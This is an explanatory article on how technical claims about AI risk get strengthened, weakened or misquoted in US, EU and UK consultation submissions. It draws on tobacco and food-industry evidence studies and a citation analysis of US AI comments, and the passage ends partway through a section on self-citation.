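# How technical claims about AI risk change in policy consultation submissions

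## What are AI consultations, and what must governments do with the replies?

A consultation is a formal invitation from a government or a parliament to send written views on a proposal or a question. Officials in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom hold consultations before they make rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They publish a draft or a list of questions, set a deadline and collect the replies. US agencies call these replies "public comments", the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws) calls them "feedback" or "contributions", and UK parliamentary committees call them "written evidence". The word "submission" covers all of them.

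Many submissions on AI make technical claims, for instance that a model can help someone build a weapon, or that no reliable test for this exists. Officials often depend on outsiders for such knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that the firms a regulator oversees are often best placed to produce the expertise it needs. The three systems differ considerably in what a government must do with a submission and in the consequences of getting a technical claim wrong.

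### The United States

Congress tends to write broad statutes and leave federal agencies to turn them into specific rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. Agencies make the vast majority of their rules this way, according to *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017), a Congressional Research Service report.

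The Act requires only that agencies consider comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces the duty to answer them to the courts. For decades judges treated a failure to answer as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described the answer as a procedural step that the Act itself requires. The duty covers only "significant" comments, which courts commonly define as relevant comments that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them. An agency need not answer a comment that is obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. The line is hard to draw in practice. In two cases over the same tax regulation, one appeals court decided that the Treasury had answered a land conservation group's warning too briefly, and another decided that the warning was too vague to need an answer.

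A court can stop a rule if the agency fails to answer an objection. In 2024 the Supreme Court put a federal air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had given no reasoned reply to one industry objection. Four dissenting justices thought that only one of the many comments had raised the point, and that it had done so ambiguously. An agency that must answer a comment does not necessarily have to change the rule.

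The duty favours precise technical claims, because a specific, documented objection is hard to ignore and an agency that builds a rule on a shaky claim may have to defend the rule before a judge. Most courts also expect the agency to disclose the scientific data behind its proposal, which gives commenters something definite to check. But if agencies can skip "speculative" comments, they can probably set aside a careful sentence full of hedges (words such as "may" or "in our tests", which weaken a claim or limit when it holds) more easily than a flat assertion. Levin also relays the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's worry that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with material for strategic advantage. Wagner calls the result information capture, meaning control over a regulator's decisions gained through the volume and technical complexity of what the regulator has to read.

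None of these duties attaches to a request for information, which is an agency's call for views that proposes no rule. The agency may quote the replies, use them or leave them in a folder. Two other procedures sit in between:

- An advance notice of proposed rulemaking tests reactions to an idea early on. The agency cannot rest a final rule on those comments alone and must still publish a proposed rule, as Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary* notes.
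- An interim final rule takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. Some courts have doubted that agencies take such late comments seriously. The Commerce Department used this route in January 2025 for a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, which it abandoned a few months later.

Most of what people loosely call US "AI rulemaking" has so far been requests for information. The two best known are the 2023 request on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and the White House's 2025 request on its AI Action Plan. Exceptions include a September 2024 proposal that developers of the largest models report regularly to the Commerce Department. Tran and colleagues collected 40 AI dockets (a docket is the public file for one proposal or request) from 10 agencies, but they count proposed rules and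 requests for information together, so it is harder to give the exact share that are requests. They also report that many of the 40 have not led to any regulation.

Submitters have less reason to be accurate in a request for information than in a rulemaking. A company that persuades an agency to rely on a false claim in a rulemaking risks losing the resulting rule in court. A request for information produces no rule, nobody has to answer the claim, and there is no draft text for it to address, so a submitter can write for journalists, members or investors with little risk. Agencies usually post the replies online, and federal law punishes knowingly false statements to an agency, which encourages some restraint. But that law poses little risk to a submitter who drops a "may" or rounds a number up.

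However, people may be more willing to admit what they do not know when there is no particular rule to defeat, and an early call can reach researchers who would never join a legal fight. This argument and the opposing one are both about incentives, and Tran and colleagues' pooled data cannot show which effect is larger.

The executive branch can also make AI policy without a public text. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration had not yet released its framework for AI models in mid-October 2026, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders can hardly make precise technical comments on a document they have not seen.

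### The European Union

The EU's founding treaty obliges the Commission to consult widely, and the Commission's own Better Regulation Guidelines set out several stages for doing so. A call for evidence describes a problem and some options, usually for four weeks. A public consultation adds a questionnaire and normally runs for twelve weeks. Later, when the Commission drafts the detailed regulations that put a law into effect, it generally opens the draft to feedback for four weeks. Officials are supposed to publish a summary of the replies and explain how they used them, but no respondent has a right to an individual answer. In this respect an EU consultation is closer to a US request for information than to notice and comment.

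The 2024 consultation on the General-purpose AI Code of Practice was unusual because organisations and individuals could also apply to help draft the Code. The Code, published in 2025, is a voluntary document that helps providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission received almost 430 submissions, according to its *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to take part in the drafting, which may have been a better way to influence the Code than a written reply.

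Some AI consultations leave little room for claims about AI because they concern legal procedure, on which lawyers have more to say than machine-learning researchers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which the campaign group Future of Life Institute submitted in November 2026, responds to draft rules on how the Commission's AI Office would run its investigations. It covers access to case files, protection for people who supply information, and time limits. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes what appears to be the same draft, under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period within which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a cap of ten years.

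In the EU, a "request for information" is an enforcement tool, not a consultation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Under the AI Act, a provider that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would not face this fine for making the same statement in a public consultation.

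### The United Kingdom

UK departments consult through white papers, which set out a proposed policy, and through calls for evidence, which mostly ask questions. No general statute forces them to consult. Once they do, however, judges hold them to four standards, which grew out of a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent and which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014:

- The department must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
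- It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
- It must allow adequate time.
- It must conscientiously take the replies into account when it decides.

Conscientious consideration means that decision-makers must know the substance of the replies and approach them with an open mind. They do not have to agree with the replies. Unlike US agencies, they also do not have to rebut each serious objection in writing, though departments usually publish a response document anyway. A court has less to review when a department has only called for evidence, because there is no proposal on which the department might have closed its mind.

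Select committees, by contrast, are groups of MPs, peers or both that investigate a subject, invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish a report. They can recommend rules but cannot make them. They also have powers that departments running a consultation lack. For example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), can require people to submit written evidence and documents. Deliberately misleading a committee can count as contempt of Parliament, although punishment is very rare.

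The Government must respond to the committee, but not to the people who sent evidence. Its response can also be late. The human rights committee published its report on 14 September 2026 and the Government had two months to respond, but no response had appeared by 17 November.

Committees can also test a written claim by asking about it in person. When the Commons business committee opened an AI safety inquiry in October 2026, it first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Most written submissions never get this kind of questioning.

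### The main AI consultations

The totals below are the governments' or parliaments' own. A dash means that there is no confirmed total.

| Date | Consultation | Subject | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–June 2020 | EU White Paper on AI | Whether and how to regulate high-risk AI | Over 1,200 |
| Mar–June 2023 | UK White Paper on AI regulation | Leaving AI to existing regulators under shared principles | Just over 400 |
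| Apr–June 2023 | US NTIA request on AI accountability | Audits, assessments and other checks on AI systems | Over 1,450 |
| July–Sept 2023 | UK House of Lords inquiry | Large language models | Over 900 pages of evidence |
| July–Sept 2024 | EU Code of Practice | Duties of general-purpose AI providers | Almost 430 |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | US AI Action Plan request | Priorities for national AI policy | 10,068 |
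| Jan–Mar 2026 | US standards institute (NIST) request | Security of AI agents | – |
| Autumn 2026 | EU draft implementing regulation | How the AI Office conducts enforcement cases | – |
| Sept 2026 | UK government call for evidence | Data regulation and AI | – |
| From Nov 2026 | UK Commons committee call for evidence | A global convention on AI safety | – |

Consultation questions can be broad. The Lords inquiry's report covered open and closed models, copyright, catastrophic risk and mandatory safety tests, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the industry body techUK. The questions in the September 2026 row are narrower, and the campaign group Privacy International replied to them in *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The latest UK call came out alongside the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's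 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which notes that the UK still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models.

The number of replies is a poor measure of how much evidence officials received, since a consultation with 10,000 replies may contain fewer technical arguments than one with 400. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages. After removing duplicates and unreadable files, they had 2,664. Page length is a crude filter because it would exclude a two-paragraph note from a specialist along with the form letters.

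### Who replies

Tran and colleagues classify US commenters as individuals, civil society organisations, businesses, trade associations and coalitions, universities, or government bodies. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments that the researchers set aside, about three in five of all the comments collected. Businesses were the largest group among the longer documents that remained, with 709.

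The Commission's list for the Code of Practice separates providers of general-purpose models from "downstream" providers, who build products on other people's models, and counts rights holders such as publishers as a separate group. The first distinction is useful for technical claims because a downstream company may want the model's developer to do more testing, while the developer may want to do less. The US scheme would count both as "business".

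Any of these groups can be an interested party, meaning anyone whose finances, standing or mission the government's decision helps or harms. That includes a campaign group whose donors care about catastrophic risk, and a university laboratory that hopes for research funding too.

### What they make claims about

The terms "capability evaluation" and "open-weight model" come up often. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. For example, testers might give the model a simulated company network and record whether it breaks in. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The Commons business committee describes such models as easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

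A company safety framework is a document that sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Providers that follow the EU Code must also state in their frameworks who oversees risk in the company, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

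The claims are mostly of three kinds. A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as "the model broke into the test network in seven of ten attempts". A risk claim is about harm in the world, for example that releasing this model would lead to more successful cyberattacks. A feasibility claim is about whether developers can meet a proposed duty with existing techniques at a bearable cost. In AI consultations that duty is very often evaluation, so the claim is about whether anyone can reliably test for a danger before release.

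An official would have to check each of them differently. Someone with access to the model can rerun the network test. No single experiment settles the risk claim, because it also depends on who would use the model, what those people could already do and how quickly defenders would react. The company that would have to carry out the duty often holds the facts behind a feasibility claim, such as staff time, computing costs and how often the tests fail.

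## In what ways can a technical claim change between the research and the submission?

A submission usually restates research in a sentence or two for an official who may never read the original. The source claim is the statement as it appears in the research, test report or dataset. A claim transformation is a change in the claim's strength, scope, numbers, sourcing or policy conclusion when a submission restates it. Transformations range from trivial changes to reversals of the claim's meaning.

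An invented test result helps to show how they work:

> In our tests, Model A took control of a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts (30%; 95% confidence interval 12% to 54%). The network had known security flaws and no defenders. When we switched on monitoring software, Model A failed in all 5 attempts. An older model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts on the undefended network. These results may not carry over to real company networks.

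The confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. It is wide here because there were only 20 attempts.

### The parts of a claim

A writer can change the parts of this result one at a time. The result concerns a particular system (Model A) under particular conditions (a simulated network with known flaws and no defenders). The testers limit the strength of their claim with the hedges "in our tests" and "may not". The claim also includes numbers, and it rests on the authority of the testers, who describe what they did. A submission normally adds a policy that supposedly follows from the result, although the testers proposed none.

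The main transformations are these:

- Dropping a hedge makes the claim stronger. "May be able to take control of some networks" becomes "can take control of networks".
- Adding a hedge makes it weaker. A developer might write that Model A "may show some limited ability", although the testers simply counted six successes.
- Widening the scope changes the system or the conditions, so that "Model A" becomes "AI" or a simulated network becomes "company networks".
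- Narrowing the scope does the reverse. A writer could dismiss the network as "one artificial exercise built to fail", although the testers said only that it had known flaws and no defenders.
- Changing the number includes rounding up, quoting one end of a range and giving a percentage without the count behind it.
- Citing selectively means reporting the results that help and leaving out the ones that do not, whether they come from the same source or from other research.
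- Turning "not shown" into "shown not to be" treats missing evidence as a negative finding. Model A failed five times against the monitoring software. But a model with an unchanged 30% success rate would fail five times in a row about one time in six, so the test does not even establish that the software helped.
- Replacing the source with the speaker's authority ("our engineers know from experience") removes the document that a reader could have checked.
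- Sliding from a finding to a policy demand attaches a "therefore" to a result that cannot support it alone.

People who report science to the public make several of the same changes. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from scientific papers with a news report or tweet about each and asked people with relevant degrees to rate them. The level of certainty differed in 60% of the pairs, and in 49% the report was more general than the paper. The reports presented 15% of the findings that papers stated with certainty as uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones as certain.

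These rates are probably too high for science reporting as a whole, because the researchers left out reports that nearly repeated the paper. Their raters also often disagreed, so some of the apparent changes may be noise. The best automatic detectors were unreliable too, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, journalists do change claims, and most of them are not lobbying anyone, so a changed claim in a submission does not by itself point to a lobbying motive.

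### One result, rewritten twice

An opponent of regulation might turn the invented result into this:

> Testing shows that today's AI models cannot break into a defended company network. Even with no defences in the way, the model failed 70% of the time. Our own security engineers see no meaningful new threat. Mandatory testing before release is therefore unnecessary.

| Submission | Source | Change |
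|---|---|---|
| "Testing shows" | "In our tests"; "may not carry over" | Drops both hedges |
| "today's AI models" | Model A | Widens the scope from one model to all |
| "cannot break into" | Failed in 5 of 5 attempts | Turns "not shown" into "shown not to be" |
| "a defended company network" | A simulated network with monitoring software | Widens the scope to real networks and to every kind of defence |
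| "failed 70% of the time" | 6 successes in 20; interval 12% to 54% | Changes the number: correct, but without the small sample or the interval |
| No mention of the older model | 2 successes in 20 | Cites selectively |
| "Our own security engineers see" | The testers' results | Replaces the source with the speaker's authority |
| "therefore unnecessary" | No policy | Slides to a policy demand |

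The opponent also leaves out the network's known security flaws, although mentioning them would have helped the argument.

A supporter of regulation could start from the same test and write:

> AI models can now take control of company networks, and their success rate has tripled in one generation. The true rate may be above 50%. Experts warn that criminals will soon use these systems on a large scale. The government must therefore license every such model before release.

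| Submission | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "can now take control" | "In our tests"; "may not carry over" | Drops both hedges |
| "AI models" | Model A and one older model | Widens the scope from two models to all |
| "company networks" | A simulated network with known flaws and no defenders | Widens the scope by removing every condition |
| "tripled" | 2 of 20, then 6 of 20 | Changes the number: correct, but without the counts |
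| "in one generation" | "An older model" | Adds a detail that the source does not contain |
| "may be above 50%" | Interval 12% to 54% | Cites selectively, using only the top of the range |
| No mention of the monitoring software | 5 failures in 5 attempts | Cites selectively |
| "Experts warn that criminals will soon" | Nothing about criminals | Replaces the source with unnamed authorities |
| "must therefore license" | No policy | Slides to a policy demand |

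Several of these phrases are literally true. The success rate did triple, from 10% to 30%. But if the two models were equally capable, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). By writing "may be above 50%", the writer can give the official the most alarming figure while sounding cautious and saying nothing false.

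The test shows only what the model did. It doesn't show how much harm would follow or what a rule would cost, so neither writer can use it to settle the policy question.

A fair version can fit in one sentence: "In one test, Model A took over an undefended practice network in 6 of 20 attempts but failed all 5 against a monitored one, and real networks may differ." It still leaves out the interval and the older model.

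### The tobacco submissions

Public health researchers developed the method for catching such changes, largely by studying tobacco companies. In 2012 the UK Department of Health consulted on standardised packaging, which removes all branding from cigarette packs except the name and adds large pictorial warnings. The department had commissioned a review of 37 studies, which found strong evidence that standardised packs would make tobacco less appealing and warnings more effective. Four tobacco companies opposed the policy in submissions totalling 1,521 pages.

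*Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) examined the submissions of British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco International (JTI). It compared references with the original documents, covering the passages on whether plain packs would work and parts of three expert reports that the companies had commissioned. One researcher coded the text line by line, and two others coded a 13% sample. An experienced full-time researcher needed 26 working days for 105 pages.

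They sorted the misuse of evidence into three practices:

- Misleading quoting covers misquotation, misinterpretation and what the researchers call the "tweezers" method, which lifts a phrase out of a passage and leaves its qualifications behind. They found 28 instances in 15 pages of BAT's submission and 13 in 26 pages of JTI's.
- Mimicked scientific critique looks like peer review but demands perfect studies, accepts only one research method and applies its standards unevenly.
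- Evidential landscaping promotes research on a neighbouring question and leaves out relevant research on the question at hand.

JTI, for example, quoted the government's review as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed". In the review, the same sentence went on to say that the pattern tended to support a deterrent effect. BAT noted that none of the main reasons people gave for quitting smoking in a survey involved packaging, but respondents could not have chosen packaging because the survey did not offer it as an answer.

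BAT also quoted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as estimating that the effect of graphic warnings on smoking was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". The phrase came from a technical appendix on page 230 of a 231-page document. In the same sentence, the FDA first concluded that the warnings would reduce smoking, then attributed the uncertainty to very small datasets. The uncertainty was real, and BAT could fairly have reported it next to the conclusion.

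In their reports, JTI's experts reviewed 23 of the 37 studies, all of which had findings in favour of plain packs, and judged all 23 unreliable. One expert suggested that the ideal study would randomly assign whole cities to plain or branded packs for a long period. Ulucanlar and colleagues reply that people travel between cities, so both groups would see both kinds of pack. As an example of landscaping, they note that both companies cited research on parents and friends as causes of smoking but none of the industry's internal research on packaging, some of which had become public through lawsuits.

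The companies also argued that plain packs would hurt shops and increase smuggling. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, looked at where the evidence for this came from. The four companies together cited 83 separate items, and the researchers obtained 74 of them. They classed 38 as independent of the tobacco industry and 35 as connected to it, and could not classify one. Only two of the 74, both independent, had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and neither was about packaging.

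The companies did not disclose the connection for 32 of the 35 connected items (91%). For instance, Philip Morris cited a survey in which nearly 70% of police officers expected plain packs to increase the black market, but its submission did not mention that the company had commissioned it. Such an omission changes the authority behind a claim even if the submission quotes every figure correctly, because an official who thinks the survey is independent will probably trust it more.

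The study has limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. Evans-Reeves and colleagues did not check whether the companies had interpreted the 74 items accurately. They also defined "connected" broadly enough to include an open letter from 51 Members of Parliament because seven of them had accepted JTI's hospitality. Some of the shortage of independent evidence was probably unavoidable, since no country had introduced plain packs when the companies wrote their submissions. Both tobacco studies come from tobacco control specialists at the University of Bath, who are interested parties too.

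### How to check a submission against its sources

Later studies of the food industry made the procedure more systematic. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021), in *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, applied it to 26 industry submissions to World Health Organization consultations on diet and disease. Fooks, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Corporations’ use and misuse of evidence to influence health policy*, applied it to South Africa's proposed tax on sugary drinks and call it "backward mapping". Put together, the steps are roughly as follows:

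1. List every factual claim in the submission, including claims without a reference. Lauber and colleagues found 114 claims about the effects of policies, of which 43 cited nothing specific.
2. Find each source. In the same study, another 15 claims had references that the researchers could not identify or get access to. *Strategies used by the Canadian food and beverage industry* reports a similar problem: its researchers found only 54 of 75 citations, and companies supplied none of the documents that they had described as available on request.
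3. Record who paid for the source, what kind of document it is and whether anyone outside reviewed it.
4. Compare the claim with the whole source, including its stated purpose and limitations.
5. If the source took the claim from somewhere else, go to that document and compare again.
6. Have a second person code a sample independently, and settle the differences.

A submission can attribute a claim to a source that does not contain it. The American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa wrote that people blamed a Danish soft-drinks tax for the loss of 1,300 jobs, and cited a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The report contained no figure for job losses. Fooks and colleagues traced the number, apparently through a magazine article and a think-tank paper, to a newspaper commentary by the heads of two Danish trade bodies. The commentary attributed the losses to a different tax, on saturated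 fat, and did not explain how the number was calculated.

Raw data need checking too, because a writer can choose which years to compare. Two of the South African submissions reported that sugar in the national diet had fallen by 46 kilocalories per person per day between 1991 and 2011. The figure for 1991 was the highest in the series. Between 2004 and 2013, the same data showed a rise of 38 kilocalories.

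A single bad quotation in a submission is weak evidence that lobbying caused the error, because scholars often misquote research when they aren't lobbying. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

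The food industry's record looks worse than this. Only six of the 114 claims that Lauber and colleagues examined rested on research that was both independent and peer-reviewed, and all six misrepresented that research to some degree. But six is a small number, and a single soft-drinks association made all six claims. The tobacco figures cannot be compared, because Ulucanlar and colleagues count misleading quotations per page, not as a share of all quotations.

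The direction of the errors is probably more informative than their number. Careless mistakes should sometimes hurt the writer's case, so if every mistake in a long submission helps it, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Either deliberate distortion or wishful reading could produce that pattern.

### Lying, fair summary and honest disagreement

A checker who compares a submission with its source can usually say whether the submission misstates it, but should be much slower to say that the submitter lied. A lie requires that the writer knew the claim was false and meant to deceive, and the texts seldom reveal this. In a borderline case about research on 5G mobile networks, de Vocht and Albers (2024) complain in *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative* that another paper "misrepresents, or possibly misunderstands" their work. They left both possibilities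 open even though they had written the original.

Every summary leaves something out, so a reasonable test of whether an omission is unfair is whether the missing detail would change the answer to the question the official is asking. In one of the submissions that Lauber and colleagues checked, a soft-drinks association correctly told the World Health Organization that Mexico's tax had reduced purchases of sugary drinks by an average of 6% in 2014. The association did not mention that the reduction had grown during the year and reached 12% by December, which the original study reported in its abstract. A yearly average is a normal way to summarise a year, but the omission matters here because officials deciding on a permanent tax would want to know that the effect was growing. A campaigner who quoted only the 12% would be open to the same criticism.

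A submission can reject a study's conclusion without changing the claim, provided it reports the study accurately. JTI's experts objected that surveys and experimental auctions cannot show what smokers will do in shops once every pack is plain. That is a fair point about experiments in general, and Ulucanlar and colleagues accept that one of the studies had a slightly unbalanced design. They class the critiques as mimicry because the experts misread the studies' designs, ignored their strengths and treated every limitation as enough to invalidate them. The companies also applied looser standards to research that suited them. BAT argued that plain packs might tempt young people as "forbidden fruit" on the basis of one study, which included a warning against generalising from it.

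Honest critics normally give reasons that others can examine. *Industry Use of Evidence to Influence Alcohol Policy* describes drinks companies that told the Scottish Government its evidence was incomplete or selective but presented no evaluation of it. One trade body called the evidence "very selective" while admitting that it had not analysed it in detail.

### What carries over to AI

Officials can check quotations in submissions about AI much as they would in submissions about tobacco. They don't need to know how dangerous a model is to discover that a submission dropped the qualifier "in our tests" or cited a survey that a company paid for.

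Selective citation is harder to judge. Scientists had long agreed that smoking kills, and the research on plain packs mostly agreed too, so Ulucanlar and colleagues could compare the studies the tobacco companies chose with an established body of evidence. Much about AI risk is still unsettled. Two careful people may cite different studies because they disagree about which tests are meaningful, so someone who notices that a submission leaves out a study can't always tell whether the omission is misleading.

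The same goes for demands for better evidence. The tobacco companies wanted proof that plain packs changed smoking before any government introduced them, which made proof almost impossible to get. An AI company makes a similar demand if it accepts safety rules only after a disaster that the rules are meant to prevent. Asking for evidence of the danger is more reasonable with AI, though, because people often dispute the danger itself, whereas with tobacco only the remedy was in doubt. A supporter of regulation who says that the absence of harm so far proves nothing should be able to say what evidence would count against the danger.

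The usual signs of quality need adjusting as well:

- Peer review is a poor yardstick, since preprints make up 41.9% of the research citations in the US comments on AI that Tran and colleagues collected.
- Stafford, Chikritzhs and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of the evidence submitted to Australian alcohol advertising policy consultations*, treated anything less than ten years old as recent. In AI, a submission can quote a two-year-old test perfectly and still mislead an official about current models.
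- Independence from industry is useful to know about, but AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. An official who ignored all company evidence would lose much of what anyone knows. Disclosure of who paid is a more workable demand.

The tobacco and food studies also examined only companies. People with good intentions distort evidence too. *White hat bias* (2010) documents this in obesity research and defines the term as distortion for ends that seem righteous. *Action game experimental evidence for effects on aggression and visuospatial cognition* gives an example from politics. After the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, a report commissioned by a US congressman cited the researcher Joanne Savage as supporting a link between violent media and violent crime, when she had concluded the opposite.

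Stafford and colleagues applied one coding scheme to industry and non-industry submissions on alcohol advertising. Of the evidence that industry submitters cited, 27% was highly relevant and had at least two signs of quality, compared with 58% for everyone else. But the study coded the kind of evidence cited and did not check whether it was quoted correctly, so the result does not show that health groups were more accurate. A study of AI submissions would have to check quotations by developers, campaigners and academics in the same way, preferably with coders who do not know who wrote each submission.

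## What evidence do different groups cite?

Tran and colleagues counted the sources that US commenters on AI cite. Their study is far larger than the tobacco and food studies, and it covers campaigners, universities and individuals as well as companies. But they did not check whether each source supports the claim attached to it, so their results cannot show which group is more accurate.

### How they counted

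The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules and notices, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". The search returned 208 results, from which they kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The study therefore leaves out any request that an agency dropped.

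The researchers excluded comments under two pages and another 582 that were unreadable files, supplementary attachments or copies of a campaign letter. This left 2,664 comments. They also ignored everything after a submission's first attachment, so they did not count studies that commenters attached without citing.

A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each citation together with the sentence it supported. To test the model, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. For footnotes and reference lists, both figures were 81%. Errors at this rate do little harm if they are spread evenly across groups, but they could distort the comparison if the model made more of them on, say, company comments.

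The results also depend on the instructions to the model, which counted a citation only if it had an explicit marker, such as a link, a footnote number, or an author and year. A company that wrote "we follow the NIST framework" without a link would score zero. The method may therefore miss more of companies' references than of academics', because companies often refer to documents by name. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an AI company's analysis of responses to the 2023 NTIA request, found that 27 of 52 corporations and 18 of 31 industry groups mentioned NIST, compared with 32 of 76 non-profits and 10 of 27 academic groups. Some of those mentions probably had links and would have been counted.

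Tran and colleagues ended up with 26,540 citations in four categories:

- 14,403 websites (54%)
- 5,364 research articles (20%)
- 5,095 government resources (19%)
- 1,678 legal citations (6%)

"Website" is largely a leftover category. It includes news stories and blog posts, but also technical reports that organisations publish on their own sites. An AI developer's long report on a capability evaluation would probably count as a website, just like a press release.

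### Who cites the most

By the study's estimates, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations. A raw comparison would therefore favour whichever group writes the longest comments, so the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how many citations each group would include in comments of equal length. The regression also adjusts for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract unusually many citations. Its results list only 26 of the 40 dockets, perhaps because the others had no comments left after filtering.

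The regression's rate ratios are each group's expected number of citations divided by that of businesses. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A business comment of average length contains about four citations, so the universities' ratio of 2.40 corresponds to nine or ten.

| Group | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a comment of average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
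| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

The order of the top four groups could be chance, but all four clearly cite more than businesses, and businesses cite more than individuals.

The groups also cite different kinds of source. Businesses cite far more websites than research articles (83% fewer) or legal sources (94% fewer). Universities cite research at about eight times the business rate (7.84 in the paper's text, 8.16 in its chart), but do not differ reliably from businesses in their use of other sources. Civil society organisations cite more of every kind of source than businesses do, from about twice as many government sources to about 3.4 times as much research.

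Tran and colleagues conclude that each institution mostly cites the kind of knowledge it produces, so government bodies cite government sources. Their chart only partly supports this. Government commenters cite government sources at about 3.4 times the business rate, but they cite research at 5.57 times the business rate, though the research estimate is very uncertain (2.17 to 14.29). They also write in the abstract that universities, government bodies and civil society cite significantly more legal sources than businesses, but the chart shows a reliable difference only for civil society.

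Trade associations cite about three times as many legal sources as businesses and more than twice as many government sources, but no more research. The researchers suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. This is plausible, since associations often employ lawyers to write these documents. But the regression compares the two groups as a whole and does not match associations to their members, so it cannot show that any particular firm did this.

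Fewer citations can mean weaker evidence, but they can also reflect the kind of claim being made. A developer that explains how many staff a safety test requires is reporting its own experience and may have nothing to cite. An official then has to take the company's word or ask for its records. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between the low citation counts and the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, and suspect that those calls are a way to delay.

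### Preprints

Of the 4,451 citations to research whose status the researchers could establish, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints, which are papers posted online before outside experts have reviewed them. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but no group differed reliably from any other once the researchers allowed for comment length and differences between individual organisations.

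Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Tran and colleagues compare this with a rate of "up to 66%" for computer science, which they attribute to Sutton and Gong (2017), but that study measured how many published conference papers also had a free copy on a preprint server. The 66% matches a finding in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023). Lin, Yu and colleagues traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found 66% in print under the same title and another 11% under a new one.

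So the fairer comparison is between 43.5% and 77%, a wider gap than the one in the paper. The researchers' explanation is that many of the cited preprints are recent and have had little time to get through review, which must account for some of the gap. Another possible reason is that companies and campaign groups never submit some of their papers to a journal.

Tran and colleagues also point out that 41.9% is close to the 40% that Suh and Byrne report for "AI policy documents" in 2024. The resemblance may mean little. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), a similar count, reports the share of academic papers that cite at least one preprint. For the US, this share rose from 2.78% in 2015 to 37.78% in 2024. A paper with one preprint among sixty references would count in full, so that percentage can't be compared with a share of all citations.

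### Self-citation

A commenter cites itself when it links to its own website or refers to research by someone who works there. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% did so at least once, but just 38 of them (5%) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Some may simply have written many long comments, since the 54.8% is a raw total. But even after adjusting for length and total citations, the researchers estimate that self-citation rates among organisations of the same type range from about a sixth of the typical rate to nearly six times it.

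The figures for research articles alone look different:

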